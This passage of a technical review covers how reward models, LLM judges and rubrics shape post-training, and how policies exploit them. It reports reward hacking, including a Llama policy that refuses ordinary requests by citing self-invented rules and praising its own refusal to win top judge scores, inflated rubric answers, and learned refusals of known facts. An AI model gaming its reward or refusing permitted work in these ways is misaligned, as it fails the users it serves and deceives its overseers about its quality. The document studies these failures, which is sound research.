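Here z is the judge's score, normalized within the group as in GRPO, and σ is again the logistic function. Since σ(z) lies between 0 and 1, every passing answer gets a reward above 1. The judge's score affects how passing answers rank against each other, but it cannot raise a failing answer's reward above theirs.

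The four summaries from the earlier GRPO example show the effect. The prompt asked for fewer than 100 words and no bullet points.

| Answer | Advantage, judge alone | Advantage, checker alone | Gated reward | Advantage, gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 words, plain prose | +1.34 | +1.00 | 1.79 | +1.34 |
| 120 words, plain prose | +0.45 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |
| 80 words, in bullet points | −0.45 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |
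| 40 words, plain prose, vague | −1.34 | +1.00 | 1.21 | +0.59 |

The judge's score alone reinforces the 120-word answer, while the checker alone reinforces the vague answer as strongly as the good one. The gated reward discourages both violations and reinforces the good answer more than twice as strongly as the vague one.

The gate can still let quality fall on prompts where compliance is rare, because training on them mostly rewards compliance. If the vague summary were the only one of the four to pass, its advantage would be +1.73 however badly the judge scored it.

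The unified model needed no gate. Wang and colleagues trained both modes on the judge's score, then applied constraint training only in the non-thinking mode. They suggest that without reasoning, the model is less likely to write poor answers that satisfy the checker. The skill carried over to the thinking mode, which had no constraint training and reached 85.3 on IFEval.

| Model | ArenaHard | IFEval | IFBench |
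|---|---|---|---|
| 8B thinking | 89.9 → 86.3 | 45.5 → 83.3 | 23.9 → 42.1 |
| 8B unified | 90.1 → 88.0 | 50.1 → 90.4 | 24.5 → 40.5 |
| 14B thinking | 93.1 → 90.2 | 56.2 → 81.3 | 25.6 → 40.4 |

All three models ended this stage with higher IFEval scores than they had before the judge stage, and kept most of their gain on ArenaHard. Part of the IFEval recovery came from training on the same types of constraint that IFEval tests. The rise of 15 to 18 points on IFBench is therefore better evidence of a general skill.

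The unified model lost the least on ArenaHard and gained the most on IFEval. It also received about 3,100 steps of constraint training, compared with 850 for the 8B thinking model, so these results do not show that its method was better.

### Why the best order reversed

Wang and colleagues also tried constraint training before the judge stage on the unified model and got much worse results, though they give no figures. The order probably matters because the judge stage lowered IFEval scores by 14 to 21 points, while the constraint stage lowered ArenaHard scores by only 2 to 4. A stage can repair only the damage from earlier stages, so the less harmful stage should come last.

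Three months later, in March 2026, NVIDIA reversed the order in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), training on constraints first. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. Constraint training ran for about 180 steps, with the checker as the only source of reward, and the IFBench score reached 83.1. This training could again lower chat quality, but the researchers expected later stages to recover it. Starting with constraints also gave them a strong teacher for a later distillation stage.

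The new order worked because the judge stage now had what Yang and colleagues call a negligible effect on instruction following. Several things had changed at once:

- The judge was generative: a language model with 235 billion parameters that read two answers, reasoned about their strengths and weaknesses, and then scored both. It compared every pair among the 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 comparisons.
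- The stage lasted 25 to 30 steps instead of 800 or more.
- The KL penalty had a weight of 0.03 instead of zero. Yang and colleagues added it to preserve the model's other abilities.
- Better supervised fine-tuning and a distillation stage came before the judge stage.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that a generative judge might solve the problem, and this result is consistent with that. But the run was also about thirty times shorter and used a KL penalty, which should reduce the damage with any judge. Changing only the judge, or only the length of the run, would show which difference mattered.

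The evidence for a negligible effect is also weaker than the evidence for the original loss. Yang and colleagues report IFBench but not IFEval, and IFBench scores did not show the drop in the first set of models. IFBench is a more sensitive test here because a score of 83 has plenty of room to fall. The final model scored 82.9, so little was lost overall, but that comparison covers every stage after constraint training, not just the judge stage.

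Even with the new recipe, running the judge stage in thinking and non-thinking modes together reduced instruction following so much that the model could not fully recover its earlier gains, although other benchmarks improved slightly. Yang and colleagues therefore trained only in thinking mode. The first 8B thinking model had also trained only in thinking mode and still lost 21 points on IFEval, so combining the modes does not explain the original loss.

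### Rufus-Air puts the reward model last

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recipe that Amazon published in September, provides a comparison with a much smaller judge. The team trained a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran reinforcement learning on reasoning, programming, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, and finished with training against a reward model.

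Nemotron-Cascade orders its training stages by how easily the policy could exploit each reward. Mathematics and programming come early because programs that check answers are hard to exploit. A reward model's score is easier to exploit, so it comes last, where it affects training for the shortest time. The paper acknowledges that this order does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same weights.

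The instruction-following stage used programs to check some requirements and a language model to judge others, such as whether an answer took account of an allergy the user had mentioned several turns earlier. An answer earned a reward only if it met every requirement. Chang and colleagues placed this stage early, even though it relied partly on a learned judge, because the model already followed most instructions and fooling the judge could add little to its reward. Over 90 steps, IFEval rose from 90.5 to 94.5 and IFBench from 63.8 to 77.8.

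The requirements covered only things an answer must do. Rewarding optional qualities as well, with about ten criteria per prompt, led the policy to write long, repetitive answers to satisfy as many criteria as possible. With only necessary requirements, final answers became shorter during training.

The last stage used a public reward model with 8 billion parameters and a penalty for excessive length. Chang and colleagues kept the model from iteration 29. Its score on ArenaHard v2, a newer version of the benchmark, rose from 83.1 to 89.1 on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing. Its IFBench score rose from 80.0 to 80.7.

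| | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 72B reward model | 235B generative judge | 8B reward model |
| Length of judge stage | 800–900 steps | 25–30 steps | 29 iterations |
| Constraint training | After the judge stage | Before it | Before it |
| Instruction following across the judge stage | IFEval −14 to −21; IFBench +1 to +3 | "Negligible" effect | IFBench +0.7 |

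The Rufus-Air result shows that a judge can leave instruction following intact without being generative or large. The two recipes that avoided erosion both used a short judge stage, so the amount of optimization is a more likely cause of erosion than the type of judge. But the models and their earlier training also differ, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

The choice of prompts also affected instruction following. When Chang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 prompts, instruction following got worse and the reward rose only slowly. HelpSteer3 also supplied 36,000 of the 82,000 pairs used to train the first NVIDIA judge, and the prompts for that judge stage came from the same training set. Chang and colleagues concluded that their reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer satisfied complex constraints, so they kept instruction-following prompts out of the final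 stage. They settled on HH-RLHF, an older collection of conversations with much shorter answers. Even with this data, training damaged instruction following until they filtered out examples with empty or otherwise defective responses.

These trials support a combination of NVIDIA's two explanations, in which the judge does the most harm on prompts whose constraints it cannot assess. But Chang and colleagues give no scores for the failed trials, and their reward model was much smaller than NVIDIA's.

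Putting the judge last may also have limited chat quality. The public GLM-4.5-Air, which its developers trained from the same base model, scored 60.3 on creative writing, while the finished Rufus-Air scored 53.0. Chang and colleagues did not measure creative writing before and after constraint training, so it is unclear whether that stage caused part of the gap.

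## Llama 3.1 8B trained on reasoning judges: high scores for refusing the task

The reward models behind Nemotron-Cascade and Rufus-Air gave general quality scores without any written instruction to check constraints. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on judges that had such an instruction. The prompt told each judge to consider first how precisely an answer carried out the user's instruction, and only then its helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. It also said an answer should contain neither more nor less than the user asked for. One of the policies still learned to refuse ordinary requests, and its judge gave the refusals nearly the highest possible scores.

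### A reference judge and its imitators

Like Gao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used a large model in place of people. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. It scored about 164,000 examples from the preference data for Tülu 3. Liu and colleagues then trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores.

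Some of these smaller judges output a score directly. Others, the reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, which they learned by imitating the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. The reasoning judges then went through a round of GRPO with this reward:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81

A score three points off earned 0.89, and a malformed output earned −1. This round mostly fixed formatting, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% of the total to under 1%.

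Liu and colleagues used the judges to train three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. They ran GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not seen, by default without a KL penalty. During training, the training judge and gpt-oss-120b both scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

### Judges without reasoning

Most policies trained on a non-reasoning judge eventually received the maximum score of 9 from it, but by the end of training, the reference judge's scores showed severe over-optimization for all of these policies. A larger training judge delayed the decline in the reference judge's scores and raised their peak, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the decline.

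The reference judge's prompt put instruction following first, so its falling scores suggest that the policies followed instructions less well. The scores do not show how much less, and Liu and colleagues did not run IFEval or any other benchmark that checks constraints with code.

### Judges with reasoning

Policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges earned increasingly high scores from both the training judge and the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, so these judges seemed to solve the problem. The reference score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggested that the policies had discovered an effective strategy.

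Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, justified this with a rule it had invented, and praised its own refusal. The one answer they print in full responds to a request for at least 350 words about personal habits. The reference judge accepted the invented rule and gave the refusal a 9. The refusal and its justification come to about 375 words, so the answer would also have passed a word-count check.

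The judges' prompt already warned against answers written to manipulate the score, because such answers had appeared in early trials. Liu and colleagues reworded the prompt several times to target this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still did not detect it.

The strategy also worked on a different judge. On the creative writing part of ArenaHard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares two answers, the policy scored 89.6%, between two much stronger models, OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored 39.1%, about the same as Qwen3 32B.

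The policies that started from Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B scored lower on ArenaHard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to their different starting models. A second Llama policy, trained on an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It also misled GPT-4.1, this time about what the user had asked for. The most extreme results come from policies that were trained on different judges but started from the same model.

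This is a clear judge error, since the judges were told to check for precise instruction following but gave top scores to answers that did not attempt the task. It also undermines the reference score as a stand-in for human opinion, because the Llama policy's answers got worse as its reference score rose.

### Rubrics, shorter reasoning and a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues varied the judge to find out why the reasoning judges had produced such high reference scores. The table measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b and 0 for chance.

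| Judge | Agreement | Reference score of the resulting policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Declined |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Declined |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Declined |
| 8B, short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Declined |
| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, but below long |
| 8B, long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |
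| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

The rubrics were lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt. They made the 14B judge agree with the reference judge slightly more than any other judge in the table, but did not stop the decline. The 4B judge with long reasoning agreed less, but the policies trained with it received far higher scores from the reference judge.

The judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at length probably also picked up its weaknesses, so a policy that exploited one of them could exploit the original. The results for judges that learned to reason through GRPO alone support this, because those judges were not trained on the original's reasoning and their policies did not keep getting high scores from gpt-oss-120b. If this explanation is right, the ablations show what it takes to score well with gpt-oss-120b, not which judge makes a policy follow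 instructions best.

A judge's agreement on a fixed set of answers is an unreliable guide to its effect in training for other reasons too. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ways of asking a judge whether medical and scientific answers met a list of criteria. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings from 0 to 10 were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but training on them led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties, which gives GRPO more differences to learn from.

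Liu and colleagues also tried KL penalties with weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but only on the Llama policy with the 14B non-reasoning judge. The reference score declined in a similar way at every weight. Even the largest weight was small, however. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, so under the formula for the ideal policy, a lead of one standard deviation at a weight of 0.1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by exp(10), or about 22,000. The experiment does not show whether a much stronger penalty would have helped, or whether any penalty would have prevented the refusals that the reasoning judges rewarded.

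### How often judges notice a broken constraint

Judges make many mistakes on ordinary answers, in addition to the rare mistakes that optimization can expose. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 22 judges assess instruction following. The benchmark has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 answers from 16 models. People, or programs where available, checked whether each answer met each constraint.

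The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, the judge receives a checklist of the constraints and decides whether an answer meets each one. In the second, it assesses the answers as a whole, without a checklist. All the answers to one instruction come from the same model, as in GRPO, so the judge cannot rely on differences in style between models.

The table gives results for the checklist task. For each kind of verdict, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of cases deserving that verdict that receive it. The rank correlation is 1 if the judge's verdicts put answers in the right order and 0 if the order is no better than chance.

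| Judge | F1, constraints followed | F1, constraints broken | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The first column makes the judges look better than they are. About 75% of the constraints were followed, so a judge that always answered "followed" would score roughly 0.85 in that column. A judge that always answered "broken" would score roughly 0.4 in the second column, higher than the three smallest judges in the table. Models this small are often used as training judges because they are cheap to run.

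Reward models, which can only do the second task, did worse still. The best, an 8B model called Skywork-Reward-V2, reached a rank correlation of 0.13, which would mean ordering about 57% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. NVIDIA's 72B reward model was not tested, and its high score on RewardBench is little evidence of how well it separates two similar answers when only one obeys every constraint.

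Judges were weakest on constraints of situation and style, such as a role to play or a tone to adopt. They did better on numbers and formats, which are also the constraints a program can most often check. When Wen and colleagues switched off reasoning, the rank correlation on the checklist task fell from 0.42 to 0.28 for the open-weight model GLM-4.6, and from 0.29 to 0.25 for Qwen3 32B. Answers from stronger models were harder to judge, so judging may become more difficult as a policy improves.

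*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraint following in conversations, found the opposite pattern of errors. Four judges, including gpt-oss-120b, were better at detecting violations than at confirming compliance. However, the violations came from models instructed to break one particular constraint, which probably made the violations obvious. Those in IF-RewardBench came from failed attempts to comply, which are closer to what a judge sees in training.

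### Checking constraints from a list

*IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from the team that made IF-RewardBench, presents a judge designed for this problem. One model splits the user's prompt into a checklist. A second model, IF-Critic, writes a short explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on the answer for each item. The reward is the share of items that the answer satisfies. For "summarize this report in under 100 words, no bullet points", the list would have three items, and a good 120-word summary without bullet points would earn 2/3.

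IF-Critic has 14 billion parameters and was trained on verdicts by DeepSeek-R1. To filter these verdicts, the team had two other models check the explanations. For length constraints, scripts counted the words so that DeepSeek-R1 could correct its verdict. The team kept a verdict only if at least 75% of the remaining samples agreed on it. Removing the counting scripts lowered the average F1 by 0.03 to 0.07 on the four test sets, more than removing any other single filter did.

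IF-Critic detected broken constraints better than Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini on two of the test sets and slightly worse than Gemini 3 Pro on a third. On the fourth, Multi-IF, where a program supplies the correct verdicts, IF-Critic had an F1 of 0.84 for broken constraints, compared with 0.90 for o4-mini.

The more important test is how a policy behaves after training on the judge's verdicts. The team ran GRPO on 18,500 prompts with many constraints, using three sources of reward, and measured compliance on Multi-IF. The figures are for the first turn of each conversation.

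| Source of reward | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76.1 | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model | 75.3 | 75.6 |
| QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model | 78.6 | 80.7 |
| IF-Critic | 81.9 | 83.8 |

A program checks these answers, so the gains cannot come from fooling another judge. A closely related version of the reward model ranked answers barely better than chance in IF-RewardBench. Training on the reward model lowered compliance by less than 1 point in the Qwen policy and raised it by 2.4 points in the Llama policy. A judge that is poor at assessing constraints may provide little guidance, which would not by itself explain a large loss like the one on IFEval in Nemotron-Cascade.

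A checklist can also make each judgment easier by narrowing what the judge reads. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) attaches each constraint to one section of a document and scores it only against that section. Its judge, Gemma 4 31B, still reached an F1 of only 0.73 against human verdicts, so a checklist reduces judge error but doesn't eliminate it.

### Judge ability or the gap between judge and policy

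Developers could try to limit judge error by choosing a better judge or by keeping the judge much more capable than the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested which matters more, using grade-school math problems with known answers. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Eight judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, read a problem and a proposed solution and decided whether the final answer was correct, without seeing the right answer. Training used GRPO with no KL penalty for 150 to 250 steps.

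The table shows the seven judges used to train the smaller policy. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start. The policy initially solved 33% of held-out problems.

| Judge | AUC at start | Wrong solutions accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
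|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 9% |

Even the best judge accepted almost half of the wrong solutions by the end. Most of the wrong solutions it accepted were fluent attempts with an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong final sum. Across all 12 pairs of policy and judge, the average gain in problems solved never exceeded 4 percentage points. In a control run that rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller policy had no clear gain in the control run either, so its lack of improvement with the judges does not show a fault in them.

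The problem tended to end up less severe when the judge had a higher AUC (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Its severity correlated more weakly with the gap in ability between judge and policy (−0.30), and that interval included zero.

The gap also did not predict how soon a judge was fooled. The 0.5B policy with the 3B Qwen judge had a wider gap than the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge, so if the gap explanation were right, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to be fooled. Instead, it crossed Wang's threshold after about 26 steps, while the 7B judge took about 90. A second comparison that Wang had also chosen in advance gave the same result. But 12 pairs were too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and only one judge was smaller than its policy.

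In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, an 8B policy also earned high scores for refusals from the far larger gpt-oss-120b, so a wide gap between policy and judge does not guarantee safety. Both experiments suggest that a stronger judge of the same family delays exploitation. However, Wang's task was mathematics, and a judge's ability to check mathematics may not predict its ability to check tone or format.

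### Errors that spread to new prompts

A judge's average accuracy also doesn't show whether its mistakes follow a pattern. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge wrongly rewarded an individual answer, the model learned that answer for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

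A judge's mistakes spread much further when they affect a whole category of questions. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. Despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2, the trained policy refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind, although it had known all the answers before training. It still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day states.

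Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by setting the 12 verdicts by hand. With a more lenient grader, the policy refused 5% of the new former-state questions when they accepted all 12 answers and 90% when they rejected all 12. The policy's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges did not help because the judges shared the same uncertainty, although Liu and colleagues had suggested combining several judges to make scoring more robust.

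Preferences about form also carry over to new questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs, which can lead directly to broken word limits. Yue and Vance did not test other constraints, but their results suggest that a judge that regularly misses one type of violation could do more damage than one that makes as many errors at random. Developers would need to measure a judge's errors separately for each type of constraint to find such a pattern.

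## Medical and science rubrics: listed criteria improved while overall quality fell

With a rubric reward, the judge assesses each criterion in a written list instead of giving a single verdict, so developers can see where a score comes from. Researchers have tested such rewards mainly on medical and scientific questions, where an answer needs many parts that no program can check. The trained policies met more of the listed criteria, but other judges often rated their answers worse overall.

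### From a list of criteria to a reward

A rubric works like IF-Critic's checklist, except that each criterion has a weight. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

reward = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Some rubrics also list faults that lower an answer's reward.

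Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report in under 100 words, and the rubric has three criteria (the weights are invented):

| Criterion | Weight | 95-word summary | 150-word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the main finding | 5 | Met | Met |
| Gives all three recommendations | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Stays under 100 words | 2 | Met | Not met |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **0.8** |

The rubric shows why the longer summary won, which a reward model's single number would not, and a developer who disagreed could change the weights. During training, however, GRPO uses only the total score, so it reinforces the summary that breaks the word limit. This is a score conflict, even though the rubric includes that instruction and the judge made no mistake.

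### Exploiting a weak judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a policy's improvement on a rubric comes from the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5 7B using GRPO with a KL penalty weight of 0.01, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b.

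A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same criteria but did not influence training. On the starting model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is then

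weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The medical policy trained with the weak judge got worse later in training. A rising rate alone would not show this, because the judge's random mistakes make up more of the new credit once real improvements run out. But the policy's score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy lost a quarter of its gain after step 200, while the policy trained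 with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

The weak judge made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. It gave credit for meeting only part of a compound requirement, for content that the answer only implied, and for material on roughly the right topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. The exploitation rate rose by about 25 points with the larger 14B and 32B policies too.

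### Judges without the rubric preferred the starting model

In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%.

The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
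|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the policy's score rose from 28% to 43% on the first kind of criterion and slipped from 52% to 50% on the second. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

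The comparison without the rubric also favored certain qualities. The panel had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors, to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer, and to rate conciseness and relevance. The 78.4% figure therefore partly reflects priorities that differ from the rubric's, though a fall in factual correctness matters under almost any priorities for medical advice.

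The reversal was smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Answers also grew less there, from about 2,100 to 3,400 characters. With the strong judge, the medical policy's overall rating still fell by 0.95 points, compared with 2.26 with the weak one.

### How easy criteria make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal and traces much of it to adding up the criteria. The experiment trained Qwen3 4B on medical rubrics for 300 steps with no KL penalty, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

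Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral to a doctor should not be buried in the text.

A weighted sum rewards each criterion by its weight, regardless of how hard it is to meet. Correctly judging how urgent a case is takes clinical reasoning, but almost any model can add a reminder to drink fluids. If the two criteria have equal weight, a policy that misjudges the urgency can make up the lost reward by adding the reminder.

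Before any training, the researchers tested this incentive by editing the starting model's answers to 300 medical questions and rescoring them. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

Their alternative, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. In the summary example, suppose the main finding and the word limit form one group with a weight of 7, and the recommendations form another with a weight of 3. The 95-word summary still earns 0.7, but the 150-word summary now earns only 0.3. An answer can still make up for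 failing one group by satisfying another, because the group scores are added together.

| Medical training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not reworded | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score from 1 to 10 for the whole answer, using the list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
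| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric recovered 38% of the lost appropriateness and also improved coverage. The all-or-nothing rule does not seem essential, since a single score for the whole answer worked just as well. None of the better rewards gives separate credit for each criterion.

Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness. The answers were still more than twice as long as the starting model's, so the test does not rule out length as a major cause. With the weighted sum, KL penalties with weights of 0.005 and 0.01 did not help much either. At 0.04, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage fell to 28.4. The penalty worked better with ProRubric, where a weight of 0.01 gave an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5.

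Supervised fine-tuning did better still. The researchers trained the same starting model on published answers, each with the best rubric score of six samples. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about the same as ProRubric's, but accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. The rubrics could therefore help select good training answers, even though optimizing their weighted sum produced bad answers.

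The result depends on the judge and the field. Appropriateness fell by 28 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which supplied the scores above, but by 8 when scored by a model from the same family as the training judge. On a more general measure of appropriateness, training on the weighted sum lowered scores by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised them by 16 in writing.

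### Effects on instruction following

These medical results concern quality in general. Neither experiment used IFEval or IFBench, and most of the criteria were not instructions from the user. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the prompt, the starting model's medical score rose from 0.25 to 0.75 without any training. The model could already do most of what the rubric rewarded once the prompt specified it. Leaving criteria unstated creates an incentive to include more material in case it meets them, which makes it harder to keep to a stated limit.

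The experiment's closest measure of instruction following is the policy's score on criteria that forbid something, which made up 5% of the rubric weight. That score fell from 59% to 53%. Many of these criteria forbid errors, such as inventing eligibility rules, so the drop is little evidence of how well the policy followed word limits or formats.

Some rubrics also contain criteria that are hard to reconcile. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one for a question about the typical age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. Two of its 16 criteria require a brief answer that stays on the age range. Others require a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and a section titled "Upper Age Limit". A policy can score higher by meeting the longer list of requirements than by being brief.

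In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this kind of trade-off in rubrics for general chat prompts. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 60 steps. On held-out prompts, compliance with "must not" criteria, which limited what an answer could contain, fell by 30 percentage points, while scores on reasoning criteria rose by 91 points. The two kinds of criteria had similar weights. Answers also became more than 50% longer.

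The direction of these changes is more credible than their size. In a sample of the training rubrics, the starting model already met 52% of the reasoning criteria, so a 91-point rise would be impossible. Only 7% of the sampled criteria were "must not" criteria, so the result for those may also be based on few examples.

Zhang and colleagues also measured instruction following directly:

| Training | IFEval | MultiChallenge | ArenaHard v2, hard prompts |
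|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 84.0 | 40.2 | 71.0 |
| Reward model with a length penalty | 79.6 | 41.8 | 71.4 |
| Rubrics for the original prompts | 80.4 | 44.5 | 68.6 |
| Rubrics for lightly reworded prompts | 82.3 | 44.6 | 67.1 |
| QUBRIC | 82.3 | 44.5 | 76.5 |

Training with rubrics for the original prompts lowered the IFEval score by 3.6 points, slightly less than training with the reward model did. Both drops are much smaller than the 14 to 21 points lost in Nemotron-Cascade, which trained for more than ten times as many steps. Scores on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, rose by about 4 points, so the training did not damage every skill involved in following a conversation.

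Evidence from October 2026 suggests that models lose conciseness rather than instruction following as a whole. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on chat rubrics and sorted the criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety. The total score rose throughout training, but the communication style score stalled. Scores on the conciseness criteria, which made up a third of that dimension's weight, fell steadily.

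The dimensions overlap, so the researchers also calculated the part of each score that the other scores could not predict. By this measure, communication style and factual reliability fell, but instruction following did not. All these scores came from the training judge, GPT-4.1 mini. Since judges often miss broken constraints, a program that checks constraints might have found a decline that this judge did not.

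### Redesigned prompts, balanced dimensions and dropout

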